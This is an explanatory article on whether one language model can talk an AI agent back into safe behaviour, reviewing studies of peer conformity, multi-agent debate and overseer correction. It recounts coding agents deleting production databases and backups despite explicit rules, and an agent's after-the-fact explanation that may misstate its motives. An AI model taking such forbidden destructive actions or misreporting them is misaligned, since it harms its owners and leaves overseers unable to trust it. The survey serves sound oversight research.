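# Can one language model reliably persuade another back into safe behaviour?

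## The question and how to measure an answer

Large language models increasingly work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf, often for long stretches with nobody watching each step. Sometimes an agent starts doing something its owner has forbidden. One possible safeguard is a second model that monitors the agent and, when it detects such behaviour, sends a message arguing that the agent should stop.

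Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a login fault on a test server and tells it to leave customer data alone. The agent hits an error, concludes that an old database is in the way, and prepares a command to delete it. A second model reads the plan and writes: "That database holds live customer records, and the owner told you to keep them. Check which server you are on first." The agent may stop and check. It may argue that the warning does not apply and delete the data anyway. Or it may stop, work on something else for twenty steps, then return to the same command. In this example, the coding agent is the target, the second model is the overseer, and its message is a corrective message.

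Such deletions do happen. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's whole production database although its instructions ruled out destructive commands. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), adds that the agent also deleted the backups and that the company, which runs a rental management platform, had a 30-hour outage. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent made by Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. A message can only help if it arrives before the command runs, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

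### How a message reaches a model

A model's next output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set by training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The context is all the text the model has available when it produces that output: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deployed it), the user's request, and everything added since. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that builds the context, calls the tools and schedules checks. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent wrote, did and got back during a task.

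An overseer that writes to a target changes only the target's context. That context also contains the task, the error messages and the target's own earlier reasoning in favour of what it is about to do, all of which influence the next output. So the message can have too little influence from the start, or it can lose its influence later, when thousands more words have accumulated or the harness has shortened the history and dropped the message.

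Agents often fail to correct an error even when their context contains evidence against it. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, an agent, a tool or a checker flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the fault. Because all of these runs failed, the figures don't measure how often a flag prevents a failure. Most of the errors were also ordinary task errors rather than unsafe acts.

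### Persuasion and its alternatives

Social scientists define persuasion broadly, as shaping, reinforcing or altering someone's mental state or response. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to conversations between models. For correction, a narrower definition is more useful, in which the overseer gives reasons and the target still chooses its next action.

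A command, like an argument, reaches the target model through its context, but its effect depends on who sends it. Developers train models to give some sources, such as the system prompt, more weight than text from a web page or a file. A command can therefore work without reasons if the target accepts the sender's authority. Most real corrective messages combine argument and command, and an experimenter can separate their effects only by keeping the argument the same and changing the sender.

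To block an action, a program in the harness checks each proposed tool call against a set of permissions and refuses the deletion, whatever the target has concluded. This leaves the target's reasoning unchanged, and the target may look for another route. Replacing goes further, because the overseer or the harness substitutes a different action or returns the agent to an earlier point and runs it again from there. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have replayed. Retraining changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every new context, but it comes too late for the current task.

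A count of prevented accidents doesn't distinguish between blocking a deletion and persuading an agent not to attempt it. If an overseer can both write to the target and refuse its tool calls, a fall in accidents may be due entirely to the refusals. Blocking is the better tool when someone can state a hazard as a rule about actions ("no deletions on this server"), and Wang and colleagues recommend fixed rules for such cases. The argument for persuasion depends on hazards that nobody wrote a rule for and situations where the overseer can write to the target's context but can't control its tools.

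### Uptake, durability and selectivity

**Uptake** is the share of unsafe or wrong cases in which the target changes as the corrective message asks:

uptake = P(safe after | unsafe before, corrective message)

The condition "unsafe before" excludes cases where the target was already behaving safely. If a target behaves safely 95% of the time without help, counting all cases would give a message with no effect a success rate of about 95%.

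Models also change their answers without persuasion, so uptake should be compared with a control, which is the same quantity measured in targets that are only asked to reconsider or that read neutral text of similar length. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) ran both controls on six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read an inserted text, and answered again, so the study measured answers rather than conduct.

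| Text between the two answers | Right answers that turned wrong | Wrong answers that turned right |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminder lines | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer | 66.5% | 6.8% |
| Six lines asserting the right answer | 25.7% | 63.1% |

Measured against the neutral lines, uptake of the right answer is 53.5 percentage points (63.1 minus 9.6). The asserting lines contained no argument and named no speaker; each read only "The answer is X." The measure of an overseer's reasoning is how much it adds beyond a bare assertion like that, which is a harder test than comparing it with no message.

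A message may also work by making the target check its work. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that in one model, polite disagreement from a user raised the share of replies with visible calculation from 15% to between 70% and 91%, for four of six wordings. With a fairly confident user, it attributes 29.7 points of the effect to replies that recomputed and 2.2 points to the rest. This may satisfy an overseer, since a target that rechecks the server name has done what the message asked. But rechecking only helps if the second answer is better. On short factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that neither bare challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers, and that the challenges made right answers wrong. A model can redo a sum but cannot work out a fact it never learned, which is a likely reason for this result.

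**Durability** is how long the change lasts without further correction:

durability over n steps = P(safe at all n later steps | changed after the message, no further message)

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, measured something close to this for opinions. They asked a model for its stance on a contested claim, argued for the opposite, asked again, put eight unrelated questions and answers in between, and asked a final time. When the argument appealed to authority, the small model GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 69.4% of trials, and changed and then reverted in 20.9%. So about 77% of the changes lasted, compared with 64% in trials without a persuasion tactic. Llama 3.1 8B, with no tactic, changed its stance and kept the change in 86.7% of trials, more often than under any of the five tactics. These control trials are needed to avoid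 crediting the arguments with all of the lasting change.

The result also depends on when and how persuasion is measured. In the conversations that Bozdag and colleagues staged about false claims, targets on average reported more agreement during the exchange than when asked for a final decision afterwards. A change in what a model says may not predict what it does. Jeong and colleagues persuaded agents on one topic, then gave them unrelated web research and coding tasks. The agents' working habits changed somewhat, but the set-ups with the largest changes in stance did not reliably have the larger changes in behaviour.

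**Selectivity** is how much more readily a target yields to good corrections than to harmful persuasion:

selectivity = P(right after | wrong before, good correction) − P(wrong after | right before, harmful persuasion)

with the matching control subtracted from each term. A target that obeys whatever it read last has an uptake near 100% and a selectivity near zero, and nobody should call it correctable in a useful sense. The models in the table are close to that. Their raw selectivity is 63.1 minus 66.5, slightly below zero. Subtracting the neutral-line control from both terms gives 53.5 minus 46.8, slightly above zero. Even the sign depends on the control.

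The two terms also differ somewhat. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models under user pushback switched from right to wrong answers in about 42% of cases and from wrong to right in about 13%. Part of that gap arises because a question has many wrong answers and only one right one. Peers also tend to mislead a model more than they correct it. For conduct, the number of options may instead favour safety, since stopping, asking the owner and checking the server are all safe.

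The quality of the message also matters. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that abandons a right answer when the user merely objects from one that abandons a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Training a model out of the first behaviour can damage the second. A low rate of harmful revision may therefore only reflect a model that rarely changes its answers, even when given good evidence.

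### A two-state example

Durability matters as well as uptake, because a target that accepts every correction can still relapse before the task ends. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe target becomes unsafe with probability q at each step. After one successful correction, the chance that it stays safe for n steps is (1 − q)^n. Over 20 steps, that is 12% if q = 0.1 and 67% if q = 0.02.

Now let the overseer keep correcting, and succeed with probability p at each unsafe step. If s is the chance that the target is safe now, the chance at the next step is

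s(1 − q) + (1 − s)p

In the long run, the safe share s settles where relapses equal corrections, sq = (1 − s)p, which gives s = p/(p + q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, s is 83%. Raising p to 0.9 increases s to 90%, while cutting q to 0.02 instead increases it to 96%.

The recurrence has some empirical support, at least for the correctness of answers. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, where p is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and q is the chance of replacing a right one with a wrong one. They estimated p and q from one round of revision, and their predictions closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds.

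A long-run share can mislead where the damage is permanent. With q = 0.1, the chance that a target gets through twenty steps without an unsafe one is 12% however large p is, because the overseer only responds after an unsafe step. That is too late if "unsafe" means that the agent has run the deletion, but there is still time if it means that the agent has started planning one. Wang and colleagues add a third state for irreversible failure. In their example, which also uses invented parameters, an agent goes wrong with probability 3% per step, and an agent that has gone wrong fails for good with probability 5% per step. Raising its chance of recovery from zero to 25% per step increases survival over 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Nearly all the value of correction here comes from intervening after the agent goes wrong but before it does harm.

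The two-state model assumes that p and q never change, that the overseer notices every unsafe step, and that the overseer never disturbs a target that is behaving well. Above all, it assumes that relapse does not depend on history. That was true by design in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, because the language model saw only its latest answer, but an agent normally sees its whole past.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later accuracy. They gave models a simple job, looking up numbers and keeping a running sum, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. If unsafe conduct works the same way, a target that the overseer corrects at step 30 will relapse more readily than one it corrects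 at step 3, because its context contains more of its own bad behaviour. It may not work the same way, since the task was arithmetic, and the accuracy of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not fall even when every earlier answer was wrong. A longer history could also help keep the target safe, because old corrections stay in the context along with old mistakes.

### Where the unsafe behaviour comes from

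The values of p and q probably depend on why the target went wrong. One possible cause is an honest mistake, where the target has a false belief about the situation and would act differently if it knew better. Judging by its headline, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* seems to describe such a case (junctions are links between folders). Here the overseer and the target have the same goal and the message supplies a missing fact, so uptake should be high and relapses few. The main obstacle is that the overseer, also a language model, may well share the target's misunderstanding.

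Behaviour can also come from pressure in the context, such as a deadline, a goal that only a forbidden step would reach, or other agents urging the target on. (Agents can also veto one another, as some did in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) A corrective message can outweigh the pressure for a while but does not remove it, so uptake would probably be decent and durability poor. The overseer might do better to get the source of the pressure changed than to repeat the message.

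The last origin is a disposition towards the unsafe behaviour in the target's weights, learned in training, perhaps because the training data rewarded it. A message may change what the target does in the current context, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't change the weights, so a new session starts with the same disposition and without the message. Agreement is also weakest as evidence in this case, since a target can write that it accepts the correction and go on as before.

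These are hard to tell apart from the outside. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed when it should have verified, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. That describes an honest mistake, but the agent had also broken an explicit rule, and its explanation is itself model output, generated afterwards in reply to an angry question. Hu and Qu found that when inserted text had moved a model to a wrong answer, the model's explanation rarely mentioned that text. An overseer that chooses its argument based on the target's account of its motives may therefore address the wrong problem.

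## Correction by peer agreement and debate

The simplest corrective message shows the target that other models have answered differently, without giving reasons. Multi-agent debate adds the reasons and repeats the exchange over several rounds. Researchers have studied both mostly with exam-style questions, so the results below concern answers rather than conduct. The last part of this section covers harmful requests, where the outcome is whether a reply is safe, but the models in those studies also only wrote text and ran no commands.

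Researchers call it conformity when a model changes its answer because others gave a different one. A revision is beneficial if it corrects a wrong answer and harmful if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The rate of beneficial revision is therefore uptake measured on answers.

### Six peers who agree

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested whether peers correct a model as readily as they mislead it. They gave four open-weight models 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven collections, ranging from logic puzzles to common misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then read six short lines under people's names, such as "I think this answer is (B)", and answered again. The researchers wrote the lines, so they controlled how many peers were right. In the unanimous conditions, all six peers gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. In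 the mixed condition, the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The rate of harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when peers were unanimously wrong, while the rate of beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when they were unanimously right.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
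|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

The averages make this asymmetry look more robust than it is. The mixed baseline already pushes models towards the right answer, which has three votes while each wrong answer has at most one. Switching to unanimous wrong peers removes those three votes and puts six on one wrong option, while switching to unanimous right peers only adds three votes to an answer that was already ahead. When measured against the neutral text that Hu and Qu used as a control, right assertions had a slightly larger effect than wrong ones.

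The models also differ widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group nearly every time, whether the group was wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Its beneficial revisions rose less than its harmful ones only because mixed peers had already corrected more than half of its errors. For Mistral-7B, right peers added more (15.5 points) than wrong peers did (9.6). Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both fit the headline result well, though Gemma hardly ever changed its answer.

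The questions open to beneficial revision are also harder on average, because they are the ones a model first got wrong, while harmful revision can only happen on questions it got right. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the peers in their experiment offered no explanation that might help a model solve a question it had missed. The data do support the more modest claim that three of these four models often follow a unanimous group, largely regardless of whether it is right. They also follow it from one error to another. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to match it, so agreement can grow in a group without any gain in accuracy.

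Giving peers titles had a smaller effect. When the researchers labelled one peer in a mixed group as, say, a team leader, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and beneficial revision fell from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous groups, a label added two or three points in either direction. A further test increased the number of labelled peers from one to five, and moves towards their answer rose by about 30 points when they were right and 28 when they were wrong. But the labelled peers all gave one answer and the unlabelled peers all gave the opposite one, so five labels also meant five votes out of six. The test therefore can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of numbers, though neither seems to have made the models more selective about which answers they adopted.

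Asking the models to think harder helped only a little. A prompt to reason step by step cut harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also cut beneficial revision under unanimous right peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. (These figures combine groups with and without labels.) The model's first chain of reasoning stays in its context, and if that reasoning led to a wrong answer, the model tends to stick with it. An extra turn for reflection gave similar results, with 41.2% harmful and 33.4% beneficial revision. Reflection was somewhat selective, reversing 47.9% of harmful revisions and 29.8% of beneficial ones, but it still lowered the rate of beneficial revision by more than a third.

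All four models came out in 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies now use as agents. More recent work partly confirms the pattern. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that a unanimously wrong panel produces about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one, compared with four times as many in Qu and colleagues' figures.

### How accurate the peers must be

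Whether listening to peers pays depends on how often they are right. Take 100 questions of which the target first gets 60 right. If unanimous peers are right on all of them, the target corrects 51.5% of its 40 errors, a gain of about 21. If they are wrong on all of them, it abandons 62.9% of its 60 right answers, a loss of about 38. Let r be the share of questions on which the peers are right. Gains and losses balance when

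r × 20.6 = (1 − r) × 37.7

which gives r = 65%. Below that, the target does better to ignore them.

The example assumes that the peers always agree with one another and that their errors are independent of the target's. It also assumes that correct peers never lead the target to abandon a correct answer, because Qu and colleagues don't report harmful revision in that condition. Finally, it compares the outcome with the target's first answer, which assumes that the target wouldn't have changed its answer without peers.

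More generally, if the target's initial accuracy is a, its rate of harmful revision H and its rate of beneficial revision B, the break-even point is

r = aH / (aH + (1 − a)B)

When H and B are equal, this reduces to r = a, so the peers only have to be more accurate than the target. In the example, the target's accuracy accounts for 60 points of the required 65%, and the asymmetry between misleading and correcting adds only 5. The disputed asymmetry therefore matters less in practice than the target's accuracy. With the same H and B, a target that is right 80% of the time needs peers that are right 83% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time needs peers that are right 96% of the time.

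If conduct works in a similar way, an overseer that comments on every step of a mostly safe agent could easily do more harm than good. It should comment only when it has some evidence that a step is unsafe, because flagged steps include far fewer good decisions that its comments could spoil.

### Changes that need no peers

In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, the models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. For 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, the researchers had each copy answer again in three separate runs from the same starting point. They only asked it to reconsider in one run, showed it the other copies' answers in another, and showed it both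 the answers and the reasoning in the third.

The copies changed 37.0% of their answers with no peer information, 46.9% after seeing peers' answers and 50.6% after seeing their reasoning as well. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if a copy kept its answer when asked to reconsider but switched to a peer's answer when it saw one. By that standard, GPT-4o conformed in 29.3% of the cases where it kept its answer when asked to reconsider.

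Even the wording of the control prompt affects how often a model changes its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Of the 960 cases of conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 swapped one wrong answer for another. These counts partly reflect opportunity, because about half of the copies that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at wrong copies that had such a peer, and matched them with right copies that had the same number of peers agreeing with them. After this adjustment, peers corrected 33.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 24.4% of right ones, the reverse of what Qu and colleagues found.

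The two studies conflict less than this suggests. A copy with no peer that agrees with it is in roughly the same position as a model facing six unanimous opponents. In that position GPT-4o was easier to mislead than to correct. It gave up right answers in 68.4% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.1%. When reasoning was shown, the figures were 95.9% and 75.8%. The advantage for correction came from copies that had some peers in agreement with them. When three of its four peers agreed with it, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer 6.3% of the time and replaced a wrong answer with the right one 18.9% of the time. Some of these groups contain only one or two hundred cases, but the pattern makes sense if a model weighs its own confidence against the number of peers who disagree, and gives way when all of them do.

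The most useful result for an overseer comes from an experiment in which Hao and colleagues chose the makeup of the peer groups. They selected 250 questions on which a copy had given a wrong answer and kept it when asked to reconsider, then varied how many of four peers gave the correct answer.

| Peers with the right answer | Target right afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
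| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

An overseer usually objects alone. These figures suggest that when three other agents in the target's context agree on a wrong course, a bare objection will rarely change the target's mind, and that a second objector may add far more than the first. The thresholds vary between models, though. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) tested opinions that have no correct answer, such as support for green energy. They found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed sides only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed sides when a minority did.

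GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so Hao and colleagues repeated the main study with two newer ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers on reconsideration. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% on reconsideration but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so seeing those answers seems to have made it less likely to change its own. Conformity was about as likely to help as to harm in both models, with 40 corrections and 39 new errors for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 39 corrections and 37 new errors for Qwen3-Plus. With so few cases, a moderate asymmetry could still exist in either direction, but these results don't support the large asymmetry found in the older models.

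A peer's plausible but wrong explanation swayed all three models more often than a wrong answer alone did (87.0% against 64.4% for GPT-4o, and 37.2% against 20.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The questions were selected because GPT-4o had seemed vulnerable on them.

### Keeping the good revisions

Hao and colleagues tried to block harmful revisions while allowing beneficial ones. They used a statistical model based only on information available before the exchange, such as confidence and the spread of answers. It predicted fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer, with an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was much worse at predicting which copies would replace a right answer with a wrong one, with an AUC of 0.66. When the researchers told the likeliest adopters to think independently, harmful and beneficial revisions both fell, and accuracy did not detectably improve.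 The same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when they targeted right copies at high risk of being misled, but they needed the answer key to identify those copies.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar result. It measures how often a model keeps a right answer against wrong peers (resistance) and how often it accepts a right answer after an initial mistake (receptivity). Six methods for reducing conformity fall on one trade-off curve, where more resistance means less receptivity, although one method can beat this trade-off under some conditions. *One Axis, No Brake* gives a reason to expect this. Separating harmful revisions from beneficial ones afterwards requires determining whether the answer was correct, so a later check is limited by how well the model can detect its own errors, unless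 the check brings in independent information.

That exception is encouraging for agents. A coding agent that reads "you are on the wrong server" can run a command to check, while a model answering an exam question usually has nothing to consult. The selectivity of peer correction on exam questions may therefore understate what is possible during a task, if the target runs the check.

### Debate and its record

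Debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested training agents through a debate game, which *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes as zero-sum: one side wins what the other loses. In that design, a judge decides between the arguments. The version in most experiments with language models is more cooperative and follows work by Yilun Du and colleagues from 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set it out as follows:

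1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. A program shows each agent the question again, together with its own last reply and those of the others, and asks for an updated answer. If the replies are too long, a model summarises them.
3. The agents reply, and the program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes the majority answer from the final round.

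A fair test compares the result of debate with a majority vote on the answers from step 1, since voting alone can beat a single agent. Wynn and colleagues ran that comparison with ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three question sets. Accuracy fell after two rounds of debate in 21 of the 30 combinations. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it fell for all ten groups. The largest drop was 12 points, for one Llama and two Mistrals on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Some groups gained, mostly on grade-school maths, where one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the results show no sign of a general benefit.

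Debate may work better on maths because agents can check each other's working line by line. Questions about everyday associations often offer little to check, so an agent relies mainly on how many others disagree with it. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

#### Sycophancy toward peers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute much of this to sycophancy toward peers, which they define as agreeing with another agent to avoid conflict and so neglecting one's assigned role. A debater's role is to defend an answer it has grounds for, and a judge's is to assess the arguments independently. Sycophancy in this sense is narrower than conformity, since a model that changes its mind after checking a peer's proof may conform without being sycophantic.

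The study measured sycophancy in two ways. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates that fail to end with every agent right, counting only those that begin with disagreement and at least one right agent. The sycophancy score is a 0-to-100 rating by another model, GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoed others without reasoning of its own. Among debaters on CommonsenseQA, this score correlated strongly (r = 0.90) with how often agents abandoned a correct position. Part of that correlation is built in, because the rating prompt tells GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match others.

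Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than those in the other debate studies, had a collapse rate of 86% on CommonsenseQA, and three copies had a rate of 49%. The collapse rate is a harsh measure because it counts both continued disagreement and agreement on a wrong answer as failures. Accuracy changed less. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6% after debating, compared with 85.5% for one copy alone, but on MMLU-Pro three copies scored 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for one. Voting may explain some of that gain, since a single copy has no other answers to vote with.

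Adding a judge to the pair of Qwen3-32B debaters brought accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 86.7%. Instructions that made the judge either more or less agreeable had little effect, perhaps because a judge has no earlier answer of its own to give up.

Instructions to the debaters mattered somewhat more. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. Groups of peacemakers usually did worst. The best groups often mixed the two, although Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B did best together on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. The widest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points.

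Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and nothing otherwise, and that their goal was to maximise the total. The idea came from political science, where small payments for correct answers make people less partisan. The agents still switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The instruction gives an agent no new way to tell which answer is correct, so an agent that takes the majority as its best evidence will follow the majority to earn the payoff.

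#### Debate against working alone

If reconsideration explains much of the change in answers, agents that revise alone should do about as well as agents that debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. A third condition replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer context alone changed the results. All three conditions ended with a vote.

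| Questions and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard maths, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
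| Hard exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the gaps for Llama could be chance, and debate used two to three and a half times as many tokens. The first two columns show that Qwen's accuracy at maths more than doubled with debate, but the agents did as well without any relevant information from their peers. Hao and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o. A majority vote among its copies was right on 77.35% of questions both after they had reconsidered alone and after they had read one another's reasoning.

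Bertalanič and Fortuna also report how often agents corrected a wrong answer from one round of debate to the next (p in the previous section's two-state example) and how often they lost a right one (q). For Ministral on maths, p was 10.7% and q was 70.0%, so the formula p/(p + q) predicts a long-run accuracy of 13%. The team scored 20.7%. In five of the six rows, the formula comes within eight points of the team's score. This is a loose check, because the scores are team votes after only three rounds, but it shows how a high q can keep a group's accuracy low even when some members keep finding the right answer. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer in 53.0% of the maths problems.

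These are small models without assigned roles, and identical agents have little to teach one another. An overseer with information that the target lacks could teach it more.

### Debate about harmful requests

The strongest evidence for debate concerns safety. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini) debate how to respond to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The prompts came from HarmBench, which asks for harmful content directly, and CoSafe, which hides the request in a longer dialogue. Each debate ran for three rounds. A separate model, LlamaGuard, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human labels on 87% of a sample.

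The researchers tried three forms of debate. In the simplest, the models read and criticised one another's replies as equals. In the second, a "devil" agent attacked each reply and an "angel" agent supported it, regardless of its content. In the third, which comes closest to having an overseer, GPT-4o-mini joined as a Socratic questioner that asked for evidence and pointed out gaps.

| Set-up | Unsafe replies, HarmBench | Unsafe replies, CoSafe |
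|---|---|---|
| One reply, no debate | 38.7% | 7.4% |
| Self-critique against a written rule | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Debate among equals | 28.8% | 6.5% |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Debate with Socratic questioner | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Questioner, plus lessons in the prompt | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Questioner, plus fine-tuning on lessons | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Questioner, plus both | 6.1% | 2.4% |
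| Questioner, plus blocking rules | 3.6% | 2.5% |

Debate with the questioner nearly halved unsafe replies on HarmBench. The debate figures average all three rounds, including the first, before the models had read anything from each other, so they may understate how safe the final replies were.

Asad and colleagues don't report uptake directly. They report the share of all round-to-round steps in which an unsafe reply became safe, which is 17.0% with the questioner, but this total includes steps that started from a safe reply. Their figures do imply a minimum uptake. Each series of three replies has two steps, so there were 34 such changes per 100 series. Unsafe replies made up 21.0% of all replies across the three rounds, or 63 per 100 series. Even if all 63 came in the first two rounds, 34 of them, or 54%, became safe in the next round. The same calculation gives at least 28% for debate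 among equals. Some of these replies would have become safe after a simple request to reconsider, and the study has no control for that.

In self-critique, a model revises its own reply according to a rule written by people. On HarmBench it scored 15.4%, better than every form of debate without memory, but on CoSafe it did worse than no intervention. Self-critique gives the model an explicit standard, which debaters have to work out for themselves. This probably helps most when the harm is obvious from the request. When the dialogue conceals the harm, a question from outside may help more.

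#### What the memory adds

Whenever a debate produced an unsafe reply, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong, and the system kept it for later debates. Asad and colleagues compared several ways of using these lessons. One puts the five most relevant lessons into the models' prompts. Another fine-tunes the models on the lessons and repeats the training after every ten new ones. A third has GPT-4o turn lessons into rules that reject a matching request before any debater sees it.

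In the terms of the previous section, only the lessons in the prompt are in-context steering, while fine-tuning is retraining and the rules are a form of blocking. The most striking result, 3.6% on HarmBench, came from the rules, so it is little evidence of whether one model can persuade another. Lessons in the prompt reduced the rate from 21.0% to 15.2%, about level with self-critique. Unlike a debate on its own, they address durability, because a lesson from one conversation carries over to the next. Combining lessons in the prompt with fine-tuning worked much better than either alone, which suggests that text and training can reinforce each other.

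Safety on these prompts is also easier to achieve than accuracy on an exam, because a model that has given a harmful answer can improve by refusing, without learning any new facts. That may be why peers helped here and so often failed to help elsewhere. However, a model could also score perfectly on HarmBench by refusing everything. Asad and colleagues checked for this with 1,000 trivia questions and found few refusals, but trivia doesn't show whether a model would refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. *The Alignment Waltz* addresses this problem by training a conversation agent and a feedback agent together, with a shared reward for replies that are safe and don't refuse needlessly.

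Debate also made some replies less safe. Llama and Phi sometimes refused briefly at first, then gave unsafe content in later rounds as they responded to the other agents' points. This happened most often in the devil and angel setup, where one agent attacked every reply, including refusals. Asad and colleagues regard these cases as useful discoveries of hidden weaknesses, which is true in a test, but the same revisions would be harmful in a deployed system.

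*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) describes a similar failure among agents that debate information from the web, some of it hazardous. Majority pressure, apparent authority and differences in confidence led the agents that settle the debate to adopt unsafe policies that the same models rejected when they decided alone.

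## Argued correction on safety questions

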